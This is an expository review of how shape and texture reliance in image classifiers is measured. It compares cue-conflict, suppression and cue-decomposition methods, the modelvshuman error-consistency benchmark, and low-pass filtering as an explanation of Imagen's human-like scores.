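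The REFINED-BIAS scores do remove one contradiction. On the older images, among ResNet-50s that differ only in training, those with a stronger texture preference are more accurate on ImageNet, but among different architectures with the same training, those with a stronger shape preference are more accurate. With the new scores, a stronger shape preference goes with higher accuracy in both comparisons. Across the ResNet-50s, higher scores on shape and on texture each go with higher accuracy too, which suggests that good classifiers use both cues.

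### What survives of the original claim

Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary ImageNet-trained CNNs mostly follow the transferred texture in their images, and two other groups have reproduced this result. ResNet-50 has a shape bias of 22.1% in the original study, 19.5% in that of Hermann and colleagues and 22.2% in that of Kim and colleagues. AlexNet varies more, at 42.9%, 28.2% and 26.4% respectively, probably because the groups used differently trained copies.

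The original paper attributed the preference for texture to the ImageNet training data, not to a fixed property of CNNs, since the same architecture came to prefer shape after different training. Experiments by Hermann and colleagues support that explanation and show how much ordinary choices, such as the way photographs are cropped, can change the result. The gap with people is smaller for vision-language models, though most remain 20 to 40 points below the human score.

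The paper's broader conclusion, that machine recognition "overly relies on object textures", is much less well supported. The conflict test measures which cue a model prefers rather than how much it relies on each, and the images favor texture in several ways. When Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time, a standard ResNet-50 depended far more on local shape than on texture.

Hoak and colleagues use ordinary photographs to defend the broader conclusion. They showed networks pictures of 56 kinds of texture and recorded the typical pattern of object classes that the networks output for each. They then labeled every ImageNet photograph with the texture whose pattern most resembled the network's output for that photograph. Networks were up to 66% more accurate on photographs labeled with the usual texture for their class than on photographs labeled with another. In ImageNet-A, a set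 of natural photographs that networks confidently misclassify, more than 90% were labeled with a texture other than the usual one for their true class.

The method itself produces part of this result. If a network mistakes a coiled snake for a honeycomb, its output resembles its output for honeycombed textures, so the method may label the photograph "honeycombed" whether or not it contains such a pattern. Ten graduate students checked the labels by choosing among four textures for each picture, and they agreed with the method 61% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Even so, the 90% figure would partly arise from any confident mistake, whatever cue caused it.

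## Testing one cue at a time by removing it

Burgert and colleagues measured how much a network relies on each cue by weakening one cue at a time, leaving the others as intact as they could, and recording what share of its accuracy the network kept. They call this method suppression. It needs no style transfer, so it also works on X-rays or satellite images, where a conflict between shape and texture is hard to define.

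| Alteration | Target | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Patch shuffling | Shape | Cut the image into square tiles and put them back in random order |
| Patch rotation | Shape | Turn each tile in place, so that contours no longer meet at the borders |
| Bilateral filter | Texture | Replace each pixel with an average of nearby pixels of similar colour |
| Gaussian blur | Texture | Replace each pixel with an average of all nearby pixels |
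| Greyscale | Colour | Keep only the brightness |
| Channel shuffling | Colour | Swap the red, green and blue values at random |

The bilateral filter smooths a cat's coat because neighbouring hairs differ little in colour. A dark sofa behind the cat contributes almost nothing to the average for pixels on the cat's back, so the outline stays fairly sharp, whereas an ordinary blur mixes the colours of the cat and the sofa.

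Shuffling with a finer grid disrupts smaller-scale structure. On a 224×224 image, a 3×3 grid gives tiles about 75 pixels wide and a 6×6 grid gives tiles about 37 pixels wide. Burgert and colleagues use the 3×3 grid to break global shape and the 6×6 grid to break local shape too.

### Checking what each alteration removes

Burgert and colleagues compared 800 altered images with their originals on four measures. A value of 1 means no loss.

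- **Local variance** is the average variance of brightness within 11×11-pixel windows, divided by the same average for the original.
- **High-frequency energy** is the share of the image's energy above a cut-off frequency, divided by that share in the original.
- **Edge similarity** compares maps of how steeply brightness changes at each pixel, using a standard index of structural similarity.
- **Gradient correlation** is the pixel-by-pixel correlation between the brightness changes in the two images, averaged over the horizontal and vertical directions.

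The average of the first two measures gives the remaining texture, and the average of the other two gives the remaining shape. The filters in the table cover 11 pixels, except for non-local means, which uses its own settings. The tile methods use the 6×6 grid.

| Alteration | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Non-local means (another edge-preserving filter) | 0.71 | 0.80 |
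| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Median filter | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Box blur | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Patch rotation | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Patch shuffling | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Gaussian blur removes about a third of the shape measure, so it is a poor test of texture alone. The bilateral filter is the best compromise between removing texture and keeping shape, but it leaves half of the texture measure.

The figures for shuffling overstate how cleanly it removes shape while keeping texture. Both shape measures compare the images pixel by pixel, so an eye that moves intact to another corner counts as lost shape. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) move an image five pixels sideways, and the shape scores fall sharply although the object is as easy to recognise as before. The perfect texture score may also be misleading,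 because Burgert and colleagues cap the texture measures at 1, which would hide any fine detail added by the borders between tiles.

### What networks and people lost

The main experiment used 50 ImageNet validation images for each of 16 everyday categories. Each of the 20 participants classified only one version of any image, either the original or one with a cue suppressed. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by noise. Participants chose from an alphabetical grid of category names, instead of the silhouette icons used in the conflict experiment, and could also click "not clear". For the networks, the researchers summed the class probabilities within each category and counted an answer as correct only if the right category's total exceeded 0.5.

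The table shows how much of its accuracy on the original images each observer kept on the altered images. The global shape results are for the 3×3 shuffle, local shape for the 6×6 shuffle, texture for the bilateral filter and colour for greyscale.

| Observer | Global shape broken | Local shape broken | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
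| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a recent CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet (a CNN) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

With basic training, ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when texture was weakened and nearly three quarters when images were shuffled in small tiles. Burgert and colleagues conclude from these losses that CNNs depend mostly on local shape. With modern training, the same architecture kept more than twice as much accuracy under the small-tile shuffle, so the weakness doesn't come from the architecture alone. Modern training doesn't always fix it, though, since EfficientNet kept only 24% of its accuracy.

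Removing one cue can understate how much a classifier relies on it if the classifier can use another cue instead. Burgert and colleagues checked for this by also suppressing two cues at once in several photograph collections. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture did, and close to zero with colour alone. These results support their ranking, but the test uses the same filters and shuffles as the main experiment and therefore has the same faults.

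### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues then trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five medical collections and five collections of satellite and aerial images. They rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and accuracy on the original images scores 1:

relative accuracy = (accuracy on altered images − chance) / (accuracy on originals − chance)

On medical images, removing colour substantially reduced performance in every collection except the chest X-rays, which are already grey. Weakening texture reduced performance moderately on tissue slides and blood cells, and little on photographs of retinas and skin. On satellite images, the networks depended heavily on texture and also on colour, while shuffling hurt them less than it hurt networks trained on everyday photographs. Many satellite classes, such as farmland and residential areas, are themselves patterns.

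The satellite results show that the bilateral filter can reveal a network's dependence on texture, so the small loss in performance on photographs can't simply mean that the filter does nothing. But a filter that removes fine crop rows may still leave coarser patterns in place, such as a zebra's broad stripes.

### Is the comparison between shape and texture fair?

Most of the 800 photographs are the ones that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, though Burgert and colleagues chose some by hand for aeroplanes, knives and ovens. Such pictures probably contain several strong cues, so a network can still be right when one is removed. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept only 62% of its accuracy when texture was weaker and 24% under the fine shuffle. The loss from weaker texture was nearly twice as large as on the selected images, though the finer classes probably account for some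 of the increase. Shuffling still did more harm than filtering, both overall and in 88% of classes. The classes least affected by shuffling include zebra, corn, stone wall and spider's web, as expected for objects with a distinctive pattern.

The scoring rule exaggerates the harm from shuffling. A network that ranks "dog" first with a total probability of 0.4 is marked wrong under the 0.5 rule, while a person who is just as unsure can click "dog" and be right. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the top-ranked category instead, the ordinary ResNet-50 kept 36% of its accuracy under the fine shuffle, up from 28%. ConvNeXtV2 rose from 65% to 75%, almost the human figure.

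Shuffling also creates false edges where unrelated tiles meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the two-pixel-wide borders from a shuffled image onto the intact original. With an 8×8 grid, these lines alone lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's score to 0.54, a loss of more than 40% of its accuracy, while full shuffling lowered it to 0.07. Burgert and colleagues point out that the lines also interrupt real contours. ConvNeXtV2 scored 0.91 with the lines alone and 0.35 with full shuffling, so most of that network's loss comes from the broken arrangement.

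A more serious problem is that the alterations differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, shuffling leaves 0.18 of shape and the bilateral filter leaves 0.52 of texture. A network that needed both cues equally might lose more from shuffling because shuffling is the harsher alteration. The two numbers cannot be used to correct for this, because they measure different properties and have no common scale.

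Jiang and colleagues tried to provide one. They describe every image with the same fixed set of hand-designed features, which record the strength of patterns of several sizes in 21 regions of the image. Using only the clean images, they find the combinations of features that best separate the 16 categories. They then calculate how well the categories separate under each alteration:

J = (spread between category averages) / (spread within categories)

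semantic degradation index = 1 − J(altered) / J(clean)

If J is 4 for clean images and 3 for blurred ones, the index is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur of varying strength to weaken texture. To disrupt shape, they used varying amounts of grid distortion, which smoothly stretches and squeezes the image without leaving tile borders. At similar values of the index, all five CNNs they tested kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. They conclude that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' finding.

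The objection about strength is sound, but the reversal is less well supported. Jiang and colleagues used the blur that removes a good deal of shape. In their own measurements, it reduced gradient correlation to 0.57, so some of the accuracy they attribute to texture probably depended on the contours it softened. They also fitted the category space, with up to 512 dimensions, on the same 800 clean images they used as the reference. With so few images for so many dimensions, the clean categories will look better separated than they would on new photographs, which may inflate the index by different amounts for the two alterations. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks, images and features they used.

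Kim and colleagues question the suppression method for a different reason. They applied it to ResNet-50s trained in ways that should increase the preference for shape, such as training on conflicting images with the shape as the correct label. It showed either no change or a shift towards texture. This is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because a network can learn to follow shape in conflicting images without relying on it more in ordinary photographs. Kim and colleagues are closer to Burgert and colleagues on the main conclusion. They put the texture preference of an ordinary ResNet-50 at 0.49 on REFINED-BIAS, compared with 0.77 on conflict images.

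### What a small tile contains

Researchers disagree about whether the detail inside a small image tile is texture or local shape. A 37-pixel tile, for example, can contain a dog's whole eye. By Kim and colleagues' definition, the eye is local shape because it doesn't repeat. When Burgert and colleagues shuffle 37-pixel tiles, they count whatever survives inside each tile as texture and consider local shape broken. With 75-pixel tiles, they count the surviving parts as local shape. Doshi and colleagues use pairs of pictures that share tiles 64 pixels wide, and they call the contents of those tiles "local texture". Geirhos and colleagues allow a texture to contain local shapes, as in their pictures of many bottles.

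Much of the dispute disappears if we describe the results in pixels. An ordinary ResNet-50 does fairly well when an image's 75-pixel pieces are shuffled and badly when the pieces are 37 pixels. It therefore needs some structure larger than the small pieces but makes limited use of how the large ones fit together. Results on the anagrams of Doshi and colleagues are consistent with this. A network gets a pair right only if it names both objects, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time. ResNet-50 scored 16.67%. A vision transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 23.61%, and one of the same size trained to match images with captions scored 77.78%, although the two transformers were almost equally accurate on ImageNet. Neither side needs to claim that ordinary CNNs recognise objects mainly by their whole outline.

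A drop in accuracy on the fine shuffle doesn't show that a network needs the original arrangement, because the shuffle would also lower the accuracy of a network that ignores arrangement completely. The largest BagNet, for example, adds up evidence from windows 33 pixels wide. In a 6×6 shuffle, only about 2% of these window positions lie wholly inside one tile, and the rest contain a false border. With a 3×3 shuffle the share is about 43%, and for 9-pixel windows in the 6×6 shuffle it is about 65%. We'd therefore expect a steep drop in accuracy between the coarse and fine grids for any network that uses local windows of moderate size, whether they contain fur or eyes.

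It remains unclear whether pieces of this size help because of their repeating patterns or because of distinct parts. To find out, an experimenter would have to keep the tiles in place and change their contents. One version would replace the inside of each tile with a synthetic pattern that has the same statistics, keeping the fur but removing the eye. The other would smooth away the fur and keep the eye's contours. Both versions would need identical tile borders and would have to remove equal amounts of information about the class, judged by something other than the tested network. A network that relies on texture should then do better on the first version, and one that relies on local shape should do better on the second.

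### Cue decomposition

A researcher can also extract each cue into its own image and test the network on the extracts, instead of weakening one cue. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025) tests 43 trained classifiers this way, using 1,200 images in 16 categories.

Their shape extract comes from edge-enhancing diffusion, which treats colour like heat spreading through a plate. Colour flows freely along an edge, while the flow across it is multiplied by

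1 / √(1 + (steepness of the edge / κ)²)

where κ is a fixed contrast setting. If the edge is ten times as steep as κ, only about a tenth of the flow gets across. After 16,384 small steps, the fur has become a smooth area of colour and the cat's outline is still there. For the texture extract, the program scatters 32 random points over the image and assigns each pixel to its nearest point, which divides the image into irregular cells. It then fills each cell with a randomly chosen piece of the same photograph.

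Let Q_S, Q_T and Q_O be a network's accuracy on shape extracts, texture extracts and originals, and let s and t be the average Q_S and Q_T of all the tested networks. Heinert and colleagues define two scores:

shape score = (Q_S / s) / (Q_S / s + Q_T / t)

robustness score = (Q_S + Q_T) / (2 × Q_O)

| Network | Shape extracts | Texture extracts | Shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 23% | 77% | 0.30 |
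| ResNet-101 | 33% | 85% | 0.36 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84% | 97% | 0.56 |
| EVA02-L (a vision transformer) | 92% | 99% | 0.58 |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 80% | 76% | 0.61 |

Heinert and colleagues' score divides by the averages of the 43 networks tested, so 0.5 marks the typical balance between shape and texture among those networks, and a different selection would change that balance. They read a score above 0.5 as a bias towards shape, but ConvNeXt-L scores 0.56 even though it recognises more texture extracts than shape extracts.

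ResNet-101's accuracies seem to contradict the results of Burgert and colleagues, whose ResNet-50 did far better on smoothed images than on shuffled ones. The diffusion probably removes much more texture than the bilateral filter does, and the networks' training and the scoring rules may also differ in ways that matter. The size of the pieces does not explain the difference, because the cells have about the same area as tiles 40 pixels wide.

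Accuracy depends heavily on the shuffling method too. Heinert and colleagues also tried an 8×8 grid of square tiles, and diamond-shaped tiles of similar size. The networks averaged 85% accuracy with irregular cells, 69% with squares and 34% with diamonds. All three methods are meant to remove shape and keep texture, and the squares and diamonds differ mainly in the angle of their borders. A single figure for accuracy "without shape" is therefore hard to interpret unless the exact method is reported with it.

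The robustness score predicted well which networks withstand other distortions. Heinert and colleagues ranked the 43 classifiers by average accuracy under changes of contrast, high-pass and low-pass filtering, noise and phase noise. The rank correlation was 95.1% with the robustness score, 88.7% with accuracy on the shape extracts alone and 79.3% with shape bias on conflict images. The robustness score's advantage isn't surprising, since it itself measures accuracy on two kinds of altered image. It gives little information about which cue makes a network robust, because it adds the two accuracies together. Their shape score, which does compare the cues, had a rank correlation of only 70.7%.

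The advantage also disappeared in semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. On street scenes, the robustness score had a rank correlation of 47.3%, compared with 76.2% for performance on the shape extracts alone.

Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024), in *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, trained networks from scratch on extracted cues. They built separate training sets for shape, texture, colour and their combinations from two collections of real photographs and one of simulated street scenes. To restrict a network to colour, they let it process only one pixel at a time. On the original images, neither shape nor texture was clearly better, but shape and colour together did surprisingly well without texture. Networks trained on shape were better at small objects and along object borders. The ranking of cues was almost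 the same for CNNs and transformers. As with networks trained on filtered images, these results show how much information each cue carries, but ordinary networks may not use all of it.

### Edge maps and sketches

Edge maps and line drawings keep contours but remove nearly everything else at once, including surface pattern, colour and most of the shading. They therefore test whether contours alone are enough for recognition, but a failure is hard to interpret because the format is unfamiliar. Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) note in *MindSet*, a collection of image sets based on 30 findings from psychology, that people recognise line drawings the first time they see them. Networks usually do poorly until they have trained on such drawings.

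Comparing images within the same format avoids some of this difficulty. Biscione and colleagues include silhouettes and line drawings in which the top part of the object is flipped left to right, which disrupts the global shape but leaves most local contours unchanged. The intact and flipped versions are equally unfamiliar kinds of picture, so a difference in accuracy between them is better evidence about global shape than a low score on either. In earlier experiments of this kind, human accuracy fell greatly, while network accuracy usually hardly changed.

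Training a network on contour images makes them familiar but doesn't necessarily give the network a strong preference for shape. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) compares networks trained on ImageNet plus contour images with networks trained on ImageNet plus contours broken into dots or short line segments. Training with the broken contours produced a higher shape bias than training with the intact ones or with photographs repainted in the styles of paintings.

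## Comparing a model's errors with people's: the modelvshuman benchmark

The tests so far count how many altered images a network gets wrong. Two observers can make the same number of errors on entirely different images, probably because they use different cues. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares networks with people image by image. Geirhos and colleagues released the images, the human answers and the scoring code as *modelvshuman*, a public Python toolbox for testing new models.

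### The images and the human answers

The benchmark has 17 image sets. Five each contain one kind of altered image: sketches, photographs repainted in the styles of paintings, edge drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images. The other twelve use the distortions from the 2018 study of human and machine vision, such as blur, noise and low contrast, mostly at several strengths. In total, 90 observers completed 85,120 trials. Four people classified each of the distortion sets, and five to ten classified each of the others.

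The observers sat in a dark room, 107 cm from a calibrated screen. Each image was about 5.6 cm wide (3 degrees of visual angle) and stayed on the screen for 200 milliseconds, followed by patterned noise. The observer then clicked one of 16 categories, guessing if unsure.

Comparing errors requires several people to classify the same images. The 2018 study showed different images to different people, so its data could be used to measure accuracy but not agreement. The researchers therefore collected new answers for all twelve distortion sets. They tested a few people in a laboratory rather than a large online sample because a laboratory let them control the timing, viewing distance and screen contrast. However, four people give only a rough estimate of how far human errors agree.

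As in the cue-conflict experiment, the brief exposure (a fifth of a second) and the noise make the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass. People might do better with more time, so a network that beats them on this benchmark may not beat people who can look for longer.

Like the earlier comparisons with people, the benchmark uses 16 broad categories. These cover 227 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and leave fine distinctions untested. The code averages the network's probabilities for the classes in each category. Geirhos and colleagues decided against retraining the last layer to give 16 answers, because the results would then depend on the training settings.

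The scores leave out the easiest level of each distortion. They also leave out every level at which people's average accuracy was below 20%, since there is little point in comparing a model's errors with guesses. As a result, the scores don't show whether a model can recognise images that people can't.

All 17 sets have equal weight, so the three eidolon sets together count three times as much as the one blurring set. The 160 edge drawings also count as much as the 1,280 cue-conflict images.

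### Three measures of likeness

The benchmark reports a model's average accuracy on the altered images and three measures of how closely the model resembles people. The first is the accuracy difference:

accuracy difference = average of (person's accuracy − model's accuracy)²

The average runs over the distortion levels, the people and the image sets. Because the gaps are squared, a value of 0.023 corresponds to a typical gap of about 15 percentage points, and 0.087 to a gap of nearly 30. A model 20 points better than people gets the same penalty as one 20 points worse.

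Observed consistency is the share of images on which a person and a model are either both right or both wrong. It is high for any two accurate observers. If both are right 95% of the time, they agree on at least 90% of the images, even if they never get the same image wrong.

Error consistency corrects for this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it as a use of Cohen's kappa, which has the same form as Fleiss' kappa but compares just two observers:

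κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and a network 70, and their answers overlap like this:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 61 | 9 |
| Network wrong | 19 | 11 |

They agree on 61 + 11 = 72 images, so observed agreement is 0.72. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so expected agreement is 0.62. Kappa is (0.72 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.26.

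The highest possible kappa in this case is 0.74, not 1. It occurs when all 70 of the network's correct answers fall on images that the person also got right, so that they agree on 90 images and kappa is (0.90 − 0.62) / 0.38. The maximum is lower when the two accuracies are further apart. If one observer is always right, kappa is 0 whatever the other does, because observed and expected agreement both equal the other observer's accuracy.

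Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa by supposing that the network copies the person's result, right or wrong, on a random share of the images and answers independently on the rest. If both have the same accuracy, kappa equals the share copied. If their accuracies differ, kappa equals that share multiplied by a correction factor. In the example above, the network would be copying about 31% of the person's results.

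Kappa also doesn't depend on which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person labels a blurred cat "dog" and a network labels it "truck", the two count as agreeing.

### Matching errors and shared cues

If two observers depend on the same cue, images in which that cue is weak should be hard for both. A kappa near zero is therefore evidence that the observers work differently, provided their accuracies allow a higher value. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) compared 16 CNNs with people. The CNNs made very similar errors to one another, but on edge drawings and cue-conflict images their errors overlapped with people's little more than expected by chance. On cue-conflict images, kappa was 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people, and 0.331 between one person and another. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, had a kappa of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50.

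Part of the result on cue-conflict images follows from the scoring. Gavrikov and colleagues note that any answer other than the shape's class counts as an error on these images, so a network that follows texture gets most of them wrong, while people get most of them right. Hermann and colleagues' ResNet-50 gave the shape's class for 11.7% of the conflict images, and the people tested by Kim and colleagues named the shape correctly 78% of the time. At those accuracies, the highest possible kappa is about 0.07. The figures come from different experiments, but a kappa of 0.068 on this set seems to add little information beyond the shape bias.

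High error consistency is even harder to interpret, because it doesn't identify the cue. Suppose a person recognises cats by their outline and a network by their fur. A cat half hidden behind a sofa shows less of both, so the person and the network may both fail on it. Photographs that are dark, cluttered or badly framed weaken most cues at once, so two observers can find the same images hard for different reasons. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann make the same point with sorting programs. Two programs can use different methods and always produce the same list, so similar output is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems use the same strategy.

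Error consistency is more informative when the experimenter also changes which cue a network prefers. The 2021 study compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a VGG-16 trained on the same photographs and with another ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in the styles of paintings. Training on such images is known to raise shape bias.

| Image set | κ with a different design, same training images | κ with the same design, repainted training images |
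|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Repainted photographs | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Edge drawings | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Cue-conflict images | 0.59 | 0.27 |

Changing the training images altered the errors more than changing the network's design. The effect almost disappears on silhouettes, which have no surface texture, so a difference in how two networks use texture can't produce different errors there. This fits the explanation that the training images changed which cues the networks use. But training on repainted photographs also makes some of the test image types more familiar, and these results can't separate the two effects.

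Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same images make the same errors because they learn the same shortcuts, which are features that predict the class in that dataset but not in general. They also compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which can learn many kinds of rule, and with BagNet-9, which can use only tiny patches of an image. ResNet-50's errors were closer to the transformer's than to BagNet-9's on all five sets, although the difference on cue-conflict images was small (0.48 against 0.44).

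### Results for 52 models in 2021

The 52 models included 24 standard CNNs trained on ImageNet, as well as vision transformers, adversarially trained networks and networks trained on up to 940 million images. On the same image sets, people averaged 0.72 in accuracy and 0.43 in error consistency with one another.

| Model (training images) | Accuracy | Accuracy difference | Observed consistency | Error consistency |
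|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student, a CNN (300 million) | 0.829 | 0.040 | 0.764 | 0.169 |
| Large vision transformer (14 million) | 0.733 | 0.035 | 0.744 | 0.206 |
| CLIP with a vision transformer (400 million) | 0.708 | 0.023 | 0.758 | 0.281 |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101, a CNN (940 million) | 0.698 | 0.028 | 0.752 | 0.237 |
| ResNet-50 (about 1.3 million) | 0.559 | 0.087 | 0.665 | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 0.501 | 0.087 | 0.649 | 0.240 |
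| AlexNet (about 1.3 million) | 0.434 | 0.118 | 0.597 | 0.165 |

The best models of 2021 roughly matched or exceeded people's accuracy on these images, and the amount of training data mattered more than the design. Their errors were still unlike people's. Noisy Student was the most accurate model and had the highest observed consistency, but its error consistency was about the same as AlexNet's. The large transformer was much more accurate than ResNet-50, but its errors were no more human-like.

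More adversarial training gave a network a stronger shape bias and slightly higher error consistency, but made it worse at handling random distortions. Rotating images by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%.

CLIP came closest to people on two of the three measures, and Geirhos and colleagues investigated why. The amount of data alone doesn't explain it, since Noisy Student had a comparable amount. About 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so they also tested whether CLIP had learned from better labels. They used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet training images and trained a ResNet-50 on the result, but it was no more robust than one trained on the original labels. Learning to match images with captions wasn't enough either, because a version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 did poorly on most of the test sets. The vision transformer and the training method seem to work only in combination.

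The gap in error consistency also differs between image sets. On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images, people were more accurate than the models, and the more accurate a model was, the more its errors resembled people's. Fine texture is missing, altered or misleading in all five of these sets. On the other twelve sets, the leading models were more accurate than people, and more accurate models did not make errors more like people's.

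This looks like evidence that better models use outlines and coarse layout more as people do, but the way kappa is calculated would produce some of the same pattern. The highest kappa a model can reach rises as its accuracy approaches people's from below, then falls as its accuracy moves past theirs.

### How certain the rankings are

The 2021 paper ranked models by error consistency without reporting how uncertain each value was. Klein and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew a new sample from the original images, allowing repeats, and recalculated the benchmark's overall average. They did this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval for each model.

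The intervals were so wide that no model was separated from its neighbours in the ranking. The difference between models and people survived, since people were still clearly more consistent with one another than models were with them. The order of the models was less solid, but it was not random. In an average round, it had a Kendall's τ of 0.88 with the published order. This statistic is the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap, so about 94% of pairs kept it. (Klein and colleagues give the share as 88%, which doesn't match their own definition.)

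Requiring that two models' intervals not overlap is a strict test of whether the models differ. All the models classify the same images and are compared with the same human answers, so an interval for the difference between two models could be narrower than their separate intervals suggest. Still, a gain of 0.01 or 0.02 over the next model on the list is weak evidence that a new design or training method has made errors more human-like.

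The main cause of the uncertainty is the small number of trials. In a simulation with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 images, which is roughly the size of the gap between people and models. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer. They also show that the correction for unequal accuracies disappears if people are right on exactly half of the images. In practice, they suggest aiming for an accuracy of about 75%, which keeps participants motivated, and never more than 90%.

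### The Imagen result

In 2023, a new kind of classifier came closer to people than any before it. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, used models that generate pictures from written descriptions, and turned them into classifiers without any further training. One of these was Google's Imagen, a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from a picture with the help of a caption. It classifies an image as follows:

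1. Add random noise to the test image.
2. For each of the 16 categories, let the model remove the noise with a caption such as "A bad photo of a dog".
3. Measure how far each result is from the original image.
4. Repeat with different amounts of noise, and choose the category with the smallest weighted average distance.

Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, an accuracy of 0.71 and a record error consistency of 0.31. Two other generative models, Stable Diffusion and Parti, had shape biases of 93% and 92%. Ordinary classifiers had never matched the human shape bias of 96%. The result seemed to bear on the old question in vision science of whether the brain recognises objects by generating explanations of what it receives from the eyes.

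Jaini and colleagues proposed, more specifically, that adding noise during training might push a diffusion model towards low frequencies, and therefore towards shape, because the noise hides fine detail. Across the models they tested, accuracy on blurred images correlated with shape bias (r = 0.59). They then trained a ResNet-50 on images with the same kind of noise, and its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%. When they also added noise to the test images, shape bias reached 78%, but accuracy fell to 0.43 and error consistency to 0.18, both lower than for the ordinary ResNet-50. They concluded that diffusion-style training was a crucial factor, but acknowledged that the models also differed in size, training data and input resolution.

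Resolution mattered a great deal. Imagen generates a small picture first and enlarges it with further networks. Jaini and colleagues used only the first stage, so they shrank every test image from 224×224 to 64×64 pixels. An image 64 pixels wide can contain at most 32 cycles of light and dark across its width, compared with 112 for the original, so shrinking it acts as a low-pass filter. This could also help explain why Imagen did much worse than people on high-pass images, although Jaini and colleagues attributed that to how they weighted the noise levels.

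### Blurring the input of an ordinary model

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, tested whether the shrinking alone could produce Imagen's scores. They used an ordinary classifier, a large open version of CLIP, with its weights unchanged. Before each test, they either shrank the images to 64×64 pixels and enlarged them again, or blurred them with a blur width of 2.5 pixels.

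| Observer | Shape bias | Error consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| CLIP, original images | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| CLIP, images shrunk and enlarged | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| CLIP, blurred images | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| CLIP, images passed through a learned filter | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

Blurring gave CLIP the same shape bias as people and halved the gap between Imagen's error consistency and people's. In nearly all the models that Wolff and colleagues tried, shape bias rose steadily with more blur, while error consistency usually rose at first and then fell. A ResNet-101 trained in the ordinary way reached a shape bias of 0.8 on blurred test images, slightly higher than that of the ResNet-50 that Jaini and colleagues had trained and tested with noise.

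A model's shape-bias score can change greatly when only the preparation of the images changes. Blurring removes much of the texture from a cue-conflict image, leaving shape as the main cue. CLIP's shape bias of 0.96 on blurred images shows that it can use shape when texture is faint, but not that it prefers shape when both cues are clear. People, by contrast, were shown the sharp images. Researchers therefore need to check how the images were prepared, including their size, before crediting a high score to a training method.

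The wording of the labels also affects the results. Jaini and colleagues found that a CLIP model had a shape bias of 80% and an accuracy of 0.55 when they described each category with one phrase, and a shape bias of 57% and an accuracy of 0.71 when they averaged over 80 phrases.

Wolff and colleagues show that low resolution is enough to produce scores like Imagen's, but not that generative training contributes nothing. They did not test Imagen on sharper images, and resolution can't explain everything, because Stable Diffusion and Parti had shape biases above 90% with inputs of 512×512 and 256×256 pixels. For error consistency, though, only Imagen's score supported the case for generative training, because Stable Diffusion scored 0.26 and Parti 0.23, no better than CLIP.

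Their own figures also need some caution. They chose the best blur width by trying several on the benchmark itself. They trained the learned filter on all the benchmark images and human answers, with none held back for testing, so its 0.38 is probably too high for new images.

A third filter, based on measurements of the human contrast sensitivity function, avoids this problem. The function describes how faint a striped pattern a person can detect at each spatial frequency. At an exposure of 200 milliseconds, people detect coarse patterns much better than fine ones. When Wolff and colleagues filtered the images to match this sensitivity, CLIP's error consistency was 0.365, about as high as with the best blur. They conclude that blurring works because it gives a network roughly the information that reaches a person's visual cortex in that time.

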